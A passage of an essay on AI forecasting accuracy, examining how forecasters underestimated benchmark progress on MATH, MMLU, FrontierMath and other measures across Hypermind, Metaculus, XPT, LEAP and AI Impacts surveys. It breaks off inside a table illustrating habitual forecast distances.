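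Dyer and Gur-Ari note that many people had expected mathematical reasoning to require major advances in model design and training, tools such as a calculator, or even "a more profound paradigm shift". Minerva needed none of these. Hendrycks and colleagues were right in 2021 that increasing model size alone wouldn't be enough, but the other improvements needed were fairly ordinary.

Other systems could have beaten the forecast too. The smallest Minerva, with about 8 billion parameters, was a twentieth of GPT-3's size. It scored 14.1% with single answers, above the 12.7% forecast, and 25.4% with voting. Google also tested davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had already released to the public, and it scored 19.1% without any of Google's extra training. The published record had stayed at 6.9% until June 2022 partly because nobody had reported how newer models did on the full test. If the question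 had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have overestimated the published record but still underestimated what AI could do.

### Money and computing

A simple model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) helps to separate the ways in which a forecast like this can go wrong. It gives each AI system a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

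score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. A forecaster can misjudge future capability by expecting developers to spend too little on computing or by failing to foresee better methods. Even a forecaster who gets capability right can still be wrong about how it translates into points on the test.

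Forecasters have made large errors about spending. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast AI and other risks. Their median forecasts for the most expensive training run in 2030 were only about $100 million to $180 million. The experts had started much higher but came down after discussion, while the superforecasters went up a little. Google trained Gemini Ultra in 2023, and outside estimates put the cost of its computing at around $190 million, more than either group's median for 2030. That same year, Cotra predicted on Planned Obsolescence that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. Developers rarely publish what their largest runs cost, so it is harder to say when one first passed that amount.

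Underestimating spending explains little of why the MATH forecast was too low, though it could badly distort a timeline. The full-sized Minerva was almost nine times as large as the mid-sized one but scored only 7 points higher with voting. Even the smallest version, which Google made by training a small PaLM model for two more weeks, beat the forecast.

Spending mattered more for MMLU. Gopher, which scored 60.0%, had 280 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. But DeepMind then gained another 7.5 points with about the same amount of computing by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more text.

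Most of the gain on MATH by June 2022 came from using an existing model better, so the 2021 forecasters' error for that date wasn't just underestimating how much companies would spend on AI. Underestimated spending may reasonably explain some later forecasts. If it were the only error, as someone who expects AI to slow down could argue, the forecasters would have been right about how much AI would improve per dollar, and fast progress would last only as long as spending kept growing quickly.

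### Percentages and log-odds

Because the curve is S-shaped, a percentage point represents different amounts of progress at different scores. Near the bottom, a system can improve a lot and gain only a few points. A common correction is to convert scores to log-odds. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In the *Rosetta Stone* model, equal gains in capability produce equal gains in log-odds.

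On MATH, the forecasters expected accuracy to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, a gain of 5.8 points or about 0.7 in log-odds. It actually rose to 50.3%, a gain of 43.4 points or about 2.6 in log-odds. They expected the ratio of right to wrong answers to double, but it rose almost fourteenfold. They predicted about an eighth of the actual gain in points and about a quarter in log-odds, so using log-odds makes the miss look smaller but doesn't explain it.

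The same conversion shows where the gain came from:

| System | MATH score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with extra exercises (2021 record) | 6.9% | | |
| PaLM | 8.8% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Minerva, one answer per problem | 33.6% | 24.8 | 1.7 |
| Minerva, vote of 64 answers | 50.3% | 16.7 | 0.7 |

Majority voting alone produced as large a gain in log-odds as the forecasters had expected from all causes together.

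The forecasters' best guesses for the four years were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%. These imply larger gains in percentage points each year, so the forecasters don't seem to have made the mistake of extending a straight line of percentages. In log-odds, the yearly steps after the first are about 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, which is fairly close to a straight line. That shape was sensible, but the forecasters predicted far too small a rise in the first year.

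Hendrycks and colleagues, who built the test, extrapolated in percentages. They had found that making GPT-2 15 times larger added 1.5 points, and a straight line from there reaches 40% at about 10³⁵ parameters. Extending the same two results in log-odds gives about 10¹⁹ parameters, which is far fewer, but still tens of millions of times the size of GPT-3. A forecaster who used this better scale in 2021 would also have concluded that nobody could reach 40% just by building a bigger model.

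A system that picks MMLU answers at random gets 25%, so the calculation has to adjust for guessing. With that adjustment, the forecast rise in log-odds was between a quarter and a half of the actual rise, depending on whether the starting point is UnifiedQA's 48.9% or the 53.9% scored by a specially trained version of GPT-3.

Experienced forecasters still misjudge the percentage scale. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd considers a bigger cause to be his uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, which led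 him to often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as developers use more computing power, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. But forecasting with the curve requires knowing its slope and where AI currently is on it. In 2021 every published MATH score was between 3% and 7%, where the curve is nearly flat and small measurement errors can change the estimated slope a lot.

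Capability also depends on more than computing power. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on technical text. This text was about 5% as large as PaLM's original training data, yet the extra training nearly quadrupled the score. A curve of scores against computing power would not have predicted that jump.

Knowing about the curve can also lead to forecasts that are too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people's predictions for that year. Some explicitly reasoned that a benchmark was on the steep middle part of its curve, and the group overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software.

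### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

After the 2022 results, Steinhardt tried forecasting for himself. In July 2022 he spent an hour with his research group listing ways to improve on Minerva and estimating how many points each would add. Some estimates came directly from published results. For example, when a mid-sized Minerva made 256 attempts at each problem, it reached the correct answer with proper reasoning at least once on 68% or more of the problems, but majority voting picked the correct answer on only 43%. A perfect way of choosing among the attempts would therefore have added about 25 points, and Steinhardt thought a gain of 8 points was easy to imagine.

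The group also used the trend in the record, which had risen by 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would reach 85% by June 2023 at that pace. Steinhardt expected about 60% of that pace, because progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big jump. This gave 71%, about the same as the list. He put the chance of no significant progress at 12%, based on how often new leading language models had appeared. He raised his median to 73% because Metaculus users expected slightly more.

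The result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. OpenAI had set the record with a version of GPT-4 that it had trained further on mathematics. For MMLU, his median forecast was 82%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* also checks whether he was right for the right reasons. OpenAI had published few details of GPT-4, so the figures in the last column are his guesses.

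| Possible source of a gain on MATH | Estimate in July 2022, in points | What happened by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better method than majority voting | 8, possibly 25 | About 10, but using training data that the rules excluded |
| More training on mathematical text | About 5 | OpenAI used less than Google had, perhaps −1 |
| Better written-out reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | About 8 |
| A better balance of model size and training text | 4, if anyone did it | About 4 |
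| A larger model | About 2 | About 5 |
| More general training text | Not on the list | About 2 |

Most of the causes Steinhardt listed did contribute, although he had expected only some of them to. He was only loosely right about the largest one. He had probably been thinking of better ways to get reasoning out of a finished model, but OpenAI instead had GPT-4 solve practice problems and trained it on the solutions that reached the correct answer. The company did this to make the solutions easier to read, and Steinhardt guesses that it also made them more accurate. On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from bigger general-purpose models.

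The sample is tiny, as Steinhardt acknowledged, and the two results are not fully independent because both records came from GPT-4. He also judged that Metaculus users had done slightly better than he had. Still, he had given his reasons in advance, and most of them held up, which is better evidence that he understood the subject than two accurate forecasts alone would be.

The 2023 results make the 2022 miss on MATH look more like a single large jump than a permanently faster trend. In log-odds, the MATH record rose by about 0.8 between June 2022 and June 2023, close to the yearly pace that Hypermind's forecasters had expected in 2021. The MMLU record, adjusted for guessing, rose by about 1.2 in the same year, while the 2021 forecasts implied about 0.3. MMLU is therefore stronger evidence that AI in general was improving faster than people thought, even though the MATH miss was more dramatic.

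### What a forecaster could have known in 2021

Steinhardt could write his list only because Google had just published Minerva. Most of the items are improvements on what Google had done. The 2021 forecasters could not have known about two of the main techniques, majority voting and the standard way of prompting models to write out their reasoning, because other researchers published them in 2022, months after the contest had stopped taking entries.

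The clues in the 2021 paper on MATH were confusing. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that extra mathematics exercises helped a small model about as much as a 130-fold increase in parameters. But that increase was worth only two or three points on this benchmark, so the result was weaker evidence for training on mathematics than it sounds. When they added text from a mathematics forum to the exercises, the score fell slightly, from 6.2% to 6.0%. Having the model write out its solutions lowered the best score from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that an early mistake threw off everything after it, and said that written-out solutions might help once models became more reliable.

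A careful forecaster who in August 2021 added up the known effects of every known technique would probably have predicted about 12.7% or lower. Samotsvety's pessimism fits this, since people who study the details more closely will give more weight to discouraging ones.

The more useful evidence in 2021 came from other benchmarks. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, Lifland says he gave too little weight to how often scores on new language tests rise quickly. On SuperGLUE, for example, AI passed the human score within about a year and a half. He also thinks he should have expected researchers to find easy improvements after GPT-3 drew so many of them to language models, even if he couldn't say what the improvements would be. The result made him somewhat less sceptical that this kind of AI could lead to human-level systems, and he moved his timeline earlier. The AI researcher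 Owain Evans argued that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% by June 2022 more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he was speaking with hindsight.

Evidence of this kind would have justified a much wider range, with meaningful probability on scores that nobody could yet explain how to reach, but not a best guess of 50%. The forecasters' best guess for MATH was therefore mostly reasonable given the evidence they had, but their narrow range was an avoidable mistake.

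Some XPT superforecasters made the same mistake a year later. In the tournament's first round, around July 2022, they gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. Minerva had just reached 50.3%, but according to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, they hadn't accounted for that result, possibly because they ran out of time. They raised their forecasts sharply in the second round, after the result was widely known.

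## Whether forecasting contests keep underestimating AI

A single miss like the one on MATH could be bad luck, but several contests have now run long enough to check whether forecasters keep erring in the same direction.

Forecasting platforms do well on most subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, apart from systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also finds the platforms well calibrated on short-range questions with precise wording. Most questions about AI test scores are of this type, so a bias toward predicting slow progress on them would be an exception to a good record.

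### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. The tournament offered cash prizes and had 111 questions, which looked between six months and more than six years ahead. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked the site's combined forecasts, as they stood when each question closed, for the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

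For each question, Prieto checked where the result fell in the forecast distribution. If a result fell at the 80th percentile, for example, forecasters had given a 20% chance to a higher one. Results should spread evenly across the percentiles if forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, but cluster at the high end if forecasters expect progress to be slower than it is. Across all 69 questions, the spread was even enough that a statistical test found no bias.

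This average combined errors in opposite directions. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in measures of computing power, such as the performance per dollar of the best graphics chips, and in the number of papers on various AI topics. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error.

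Prieto doubted that AI was getting better at tests faster than it was attracting resources or changing the world. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of new papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on how a field is growing. Forecasters who overestimated these things may not have been wrong about AI.

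The forecasts were also overconfident. Results below the forecasters' median fell below their 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With good calibration, only one in five of those results would have been below the 10th. The forecasts scored much worse than usual for Metaculus. On a scale where 0 means no better than treating every value as equally likely, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers.

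Other Metaculus results give even less sign of a slow bias. A smaller set of questions from late 2019 and early 2020, answered by top forecasters and AI safety experts, showed no bias in either direction, though only 34 had been settled. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions was inconclusive but suggested that forecasters had slightly overestimated progress. It appeared just before Hypermind's forecasters started predicting MATH scores, so the Metaculus record at the time gave them no reason to raise their predictions. But a pool of mixed questions can hide a slow bias on benchmarks, as Prieto's did.

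### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 XPT is a better test because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

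| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a test score, the probability is presumably the chance of a result at least that high. An unbiased group's probabilities would average about 50% over many questions, and both groups' averages were well below that.

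If the four outcomes were independent, an unbiased and well-calibrated group would have only about a 0.2% chance of doing as badly as the superforecasters, who gave each outcome a probability of 20.1% or lower. The chance of doing as badly as the experts would be about 4%. But the outcomes are closely related. If all four came from a single surprise, the chance of doing as badly as the superforecasters would be nearer 20%, which is not remarkable.

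The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they didn't expect all technology to develop slowly. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000.

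The climate results also make the experts' better record on AI less impressive. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Part of their advantage on AI may come from a general optimism about technology that happened to be right in that field.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change is a poor way to forecast a score rising as fast as MATH's was. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the medians still did not beat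 trend extrapolation.

### Steinhardt's ranking

In August 2023, Steinhardt ranked several groups on their MATH and MMLU forecasts from the previous year. He put Metaculus users and himself roughly tied for first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and Hypermind.

The XPT had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so Steinhardt had no results to compare its forecasts with. He used Metaculus's latest forecast for 2024 as a stand-in, since it drew on an extra year of information. According to that forecast, the MATH score had a 25% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and the MMLU score had a 50% chance. For the experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% and 30%. All four were well above the 5% that a 95th percentile implies, so both groups seemed to have underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The actual results later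 confirmed that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

Hypermind came last because of MMLU. Its forecasters did well on MATH that year, giving a narrower range than Steinhardt's that still contained the result. They also had an extra month and could read his published predictions. Two questions are too few to reliably rank groups that finished close together.

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress can stop doing so. Metaculus users had underestimated progress on benchmarks in the tournament that began in 2019, but their forecasts for June 2023, made just after Minerva's result, were about right. Hypermind's forecasters corrected their bias on MATH, where they had just been badly and publicly wrong, but their forecasts for MMLU were too low again.

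### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, panellists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, so the result should fall between those two percentiles half the time.

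These forecasters had advantages that Hypermind's lacked in 2021. Each question came with background information and past results, and the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey of about six questions. They could also learn from earlier misses. One panellist justified a high forecast by pointing out that MATH scores had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
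|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% (experts) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33% |
| Length of software task AI can do with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
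| Share of US work done with generative AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

#### Mathematics

FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score was 19% when the survey began. For the end of 2025, the median expert gave a middle range of 23% to 41%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reported a result of 40.7%, just inside that range. The panel slightly underestimated progress, but the miss was much smaller than the one on MATH in 2022. A separate group of forecasters, surveyed around the start of 2025, had a median forecast of 40%.

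The longer-range forecasts did much worse. Todd reports a score of 94% by September 2026. The median expert had expected 55% at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2030, and gave only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030. The public had expected 50% by then.

Epoch AI released an update in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. LEAP's rules call for a score on the original problems from April 2025, so the official result could be lower than 94%. In the extreme case, the best system would solve 94% of the sound problems and get no credit for any of the faulty ones. It would then score about 55% on the original set, which is what the median expert expected for the end of 2027, so progress would still be more than a year ahead of the forecast.

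Some panellists explained their low forecasts by saying that the fastest progress was over, that there was too little good training material, or that AI companies weren't interested in mathematics. One mathematician was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math". The slowdown that these reasons implied did not happen.

#### Programming

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts collected in November and December 2025. The median expert forecast that AI would score 14% on the benchmark in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level forecast for the end of 2030.

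According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. With 15 problems, a score of 33% has a sampling error of about 12 percentage points. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. The forecast was too low on either figure, but the test is too small to show by how much.

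#### Task length

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks they can do. It times human experts on each task, then estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds 80% of the time. The record was about an hour and a half when LEAP asked about it on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median forecast for the record at the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

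On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median but slightly below those of the experts and superforecasters. Todd's summary, that most people expected 3 hours and AI got there in April, is therefore a bit too harsh on those two groups. Still, they had forecast a rise over more than eight months that was almost complete in under three weeks. In October, Todd thought AI was on track to reach about six hours by the end of the year, far above all three medians.

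Superforecasters no longer always expect slower AI progress than experts do. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, while the median expert predicted 2030.

#### Revenue and use at work

According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Developers can't raise revenue just by training models on problems like those in a test, because it depends on what customers will pay for. This is only one question, though, and Todd thinks his own median forecast, $225 billion, may turn out too high.

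Panellists' forecast for AI use at work was also too low, but this was because their starting point was too low, and they expected faster growth than occurred. Most expected about 4% for the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The survey had shown them a baseline of 2% for November 2024, from an early version of a study, so they were expecting use to double. A later version of the study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%, which Murphy and colleagues now use. If use rose from 4.1% to 5.7%, it grew by about 40%.

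Most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd, who expected the same, writes that they were right.

#### Forecasting itself

LEAP also included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. ForecastBench, another Forecasting Research Institute project, compares AI systems with human forecasters on questions about future events. The median superforecaster expected AI to win by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* used a simple trend line to project a tie in late 2026.

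The trend line slightly underestimated AI's progress. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably caught up with skilled humans (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). A separate Metaculus contest had a similar result. Ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance, after leading by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 could still be right, since AI has only tied with humans so far, but the trend line gave a useful answer without relying on anyone's judgment about how AI would develop.

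### How selection could produce the pattern

Together, these results look like a long run of underestimates, but some of that pattern could come from how people choose questions and report the answers.

#### Questions about tests that AI fails

Contest organisers ask about tests that AI still fails, because a test that AI has mastered leaves nothing to predict. Researchers keep building new ones for the same reason. Because language models now score above 90% on MMLU and similar benchmarks, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) built a harder test, which they present in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

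On tests like MATH, large misses in percentage points are nearly always underestimates, because the record starts low and cannot fall. The MATH record stood at 6.9% in 2021, so the forecast of 12.7% for June 2022 could have been too high by at most 5.8 points but too low by as much as 87.3. A list of the biggest misses in points would therefore be mostly underestimates even if the forecasters had no bias.

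Percentiles avoid this problem. An unbiased forecaster who knows the starting score will see half of all results fall below their median forecasts, however low that score is. Prieto used percentiles and still found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark results, and the XPT's probabilities suggest the same bias. So the choice of hard tests doesn't explain why forecasts of benchmark progress were too slow. But question writers tend to pick tests that developers care about and are trying to improve on, so the finding might not extend to abilities that nobody measures or tries to improve.

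#### Forecasts that people repeat

People are more likely to hear about a forecast that AI beat than an accurate one, because it makes a better story. Many more people have heard about the MATH forecast than about the forecast for doctored pictures from the same 2021 contest, which AI fell short of. Counting every question in a contest, as Prieto did, corrects for this. He found that forecasters tended to predict slower progress than occurred on one kind of question, but not overall.

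Any list of results compiled before the forecasts' deadlines will contain too many underestimates. If a forecast for the end of 2030 is too low, a score may pass it years earlier and reveal the error. Nobody can be sure that a forecast is too high until the end of 2030.

This affects LEAP more than the other contests. Of the six rows in the LEAP table, only the two for the end of 2025 had reached their deadlines by December 2026. One is the FrontierMath result, which was just inside the experts' middle range, and the other is the doubtful result about AI use at work. The other four stand out because AI passed or nearly reached the forecast early. The revenue result isn't certain yet, because revenue, unlike a record score, can fall before the end of the year.

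The same thing happened with the olympiad question in the XPT. Forecasters had to predict the year in which AI would win gold, so the question had an answer by 2025 only because AI won so soon. The three remaining questions had fixed dates. Without the olympiad question, the average probability rises from 9.7% to 12.2% for superforecasters and from 24.6% to 30.0% for experts, which is still far below 50% for both groups.

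Timing can't easily explain how early some of the forecasts failed. Even if forecasters were unbiased and well calibrated, AI would sometimes pass their 2030 median before 2030, but rarely within weeks or a little over a year of the forecast. However, LEAP has asked dozens of questions, and a fair comparison will have to include all of them, once their deadlines have passed.

#### Misses with the same cause

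The benchmark misses are also far from independent. Much of the surprise comes from perhaps three developments: the methods behind Minerva and Chinchilla in 2022, GPT-4 in 2023 and, from late 2024, "reasoning" models, which developers trained to work through problems at length before answering. A forecaster who didn't foresee reasoning models would have guessed too low on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's measure and the olympiad.

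The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many of the underestimates are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters biased towards predicting slow progress are too low 80% of the time, and unbiased forecasters are too low 50% of the time. Each independent underestimate then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in favour of bias. Ten of them would give a combined ratio of about 110, while three would give about 4.

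This calculation uses only the direction of the misses. Several outcomes also fell far out in the forecasters' distributions, which is further evidence that something was wrong with the forecasts. But as Ana's example showed, overconfidence can also produce extreme misses, and Prieto found many signs of overconfidence on questions where the forecasters had expected too much.

### Solar power

Official forecasts of solar power are a well-known example of the same problem outside AI. Through much of the 2000s and 2010s, the main scenario in the International Energy Agency's annual World Energy Outlook showed the amount of solar capacity installed each year staying roughly level. Instead, annual installations rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to well over 100 in 2020. Each new edition started from the higher current figure and projected another levelling-off.

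The agency replied that these were scenarios, not forecasts. They showed what would happen under policies that governments had already adopted or announced, and governments kept adding new ones. That is a fair point, but readers who planned around the projections would still have expected far too little solar power.

The solar example avoids only one of the selection problems, since the agency projected the same quantity every year and nobody had to pick a new test that the agency would fail. The editions shared an assumption, so ten low projections were not ten independent errors. People also repeat the solar story because it is striking, and hear less about clean technologies that disappointed. The XPT's forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture were too high, so the solar example isn't evidence that experts generally underestimate new technology.

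The difference may be whether rapid growth had already started. Solar installations were growing quickly, as AI scores were in most of the later contests, and forecasters expected the growth to slow. Cheap hydrogen and large-scale carbon capture needed rapid growth that had barely started, and forecasters expected it to begin. In both cases, forecasters predicted that a trend would change, and it continued. This would help explain why simple trend rules did so well in the XPT, but it is only a guess from a few cases, and it doesn't fit MATH in 2021, when there was hardly any trend to continue.

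### Which questions show a slow bias

There is good evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate language models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Metaculus users, Hypermind's forecasters, superforecasters and experts have all done so, in contests with different rules and rewards. Experts have usually done better than superforecasters, but still not well. When the year ends, forecasters will probably prove to have underestimated METR's measure of task length too.

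Even here, the bias varies. Metaculus users were about right for June 2023, and LEAP's experts were only slightly low on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. A short deadline doesn't guarantee accuracy, since AI beat the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast within weeks, and Prieto found that Metaculus forecasts were no more accurate over shorter periods. Forecasters seem to do reasonably well when progress continues at its recent pace, and to underestimate it when it speeds up.

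Forecasts of computing hardware and numbers of papers have been too high, and forecasts of economic indicators in the Metaculus tournament showed no clear bias. Superforecasters may have underestimated company revenue, but that is only one question, and it closes at the end of December. The record contains no comparable run of underestimates for AI's effects on GDP or employment. Forecasters correctly expected those effects to be small so far, but this was easy to predict and is little evidence of whether they would foresee a large change.

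## What surveys of AI researchers show about their dates

The contests mostly covered test scores and other quantities whose current values forecasters could look up before predicting. AI researchers answering surveys have to predict something harder, the year in which AI will be able to do a given task, or even every job. They might base that year on a detailed view of AI progress, or just pick one that sounds reasonable. If they picked it without using evidence, AI could reach the milestone earlier without showing that they had misread the evidence.

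### The four surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It invites people who have recently published in leading AI venues, two conferences at first and six venues from 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey and compares it with the first two. The last two columns give the year by which the researchers collectively saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

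| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Respondents also estimate when narrower milestones will become feasible, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. The 2023 survey included 39 of these, and each respondent saw four. A milestone counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to.

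Low response rates matter if the people who ignore the invitation would have given different dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that 15% is normal for a mailing of this size, and cites a similar survey in 2025 that got only 4%. The invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that strong opinions would have less influence on who took part. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were still less likely to respond, and those who did expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A more representative sample might therefore have given a somewhat earlier date.

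### Grading the milestones

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander checked the 2016 and 2022 answers in 2023. He compared the researchers' median date for each of 32 milestones with the year AI reached it. For the 2016 survey, he counted six milestones that came earlier than the median date and six that came later. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it had not. Alexander judged their date of 2023 for the history essay exactly right.

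The 2022 answers were far less accurate. Nine milestones came early and none came late. Eight of the nine came before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance of happening. AI had reached three of the nine before the survey started. For example, a poker program had beaten leading professionals in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027.

AI Impacts had kept those questions so that the two surveys would match, and respondents may have assumed that they had misunderstood the questions. That explanation doesn't apply to five other milestones, which ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. The correlation between the order they predicted for the tasks and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. They again expected Angry Birds to come first.

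No milestone could have been late when Alexander did his grading, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. The early arrivals are better evidence than the lack of late ones. With good calibration, about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive before their 10% date, and eight had already done so. But one product accounted for five of the nine early results, so they are far from independent.

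Alexander calls his grading hard and subjective, and the 2016 result in particular depends on it. By the dates in his table, eight milestones look late rather than six, because AI reached three after the median date and had not reached five others whose date had passed. The same table lists AI as matching people at transcribing accented speech in 2022 and making new video from a 3D reconstruction in 2021, but his table for the second survey marks both as not yet reached. Without those two, the 2016 score is four early and eight late, which makes the 2016 researchers look slightly too optimistic but not badly wrong.

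He also graded what someone had actually built, whereas AI Impacts had asked what a top lab could build within a year. A milestone like Angry Birds may look late only because no rich lab worked on it. The difference makes the 2022 answers about the five ChatGPT milestones less accurate. OpenAI released ChatGPT within months of the survey, so by the survey's definition those tasks were already feasible when the researchers answered, and the correct answer was zero years.

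### The habit of naming a distance

Oddly, AI researchers forecast well in 2016 and badly in 2022, when they had better information. Alexander's explanation starts from Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to put it about 30 years away. That is close enough to interest the listener, but far enough off that nobody asks which current research will get there, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then. People who answer this way are turning a feeling about how hard the task sounds into a number of years.

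A habitual answer can look like skill. Suppose a researcher named David says "seven years" about any task that sounds moderately hard, and AI succeeds at four such tasks in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025.

| AI reaches the task in | David in 2016 says 2023 | David in 2022 says 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 years too late | 8 years too late |
| 2022 | 1 year too late | 7 years too late |
| 2024 | 1 year too early | 5 years too late |
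| 2025 | 2 years too early | 4 years too late |

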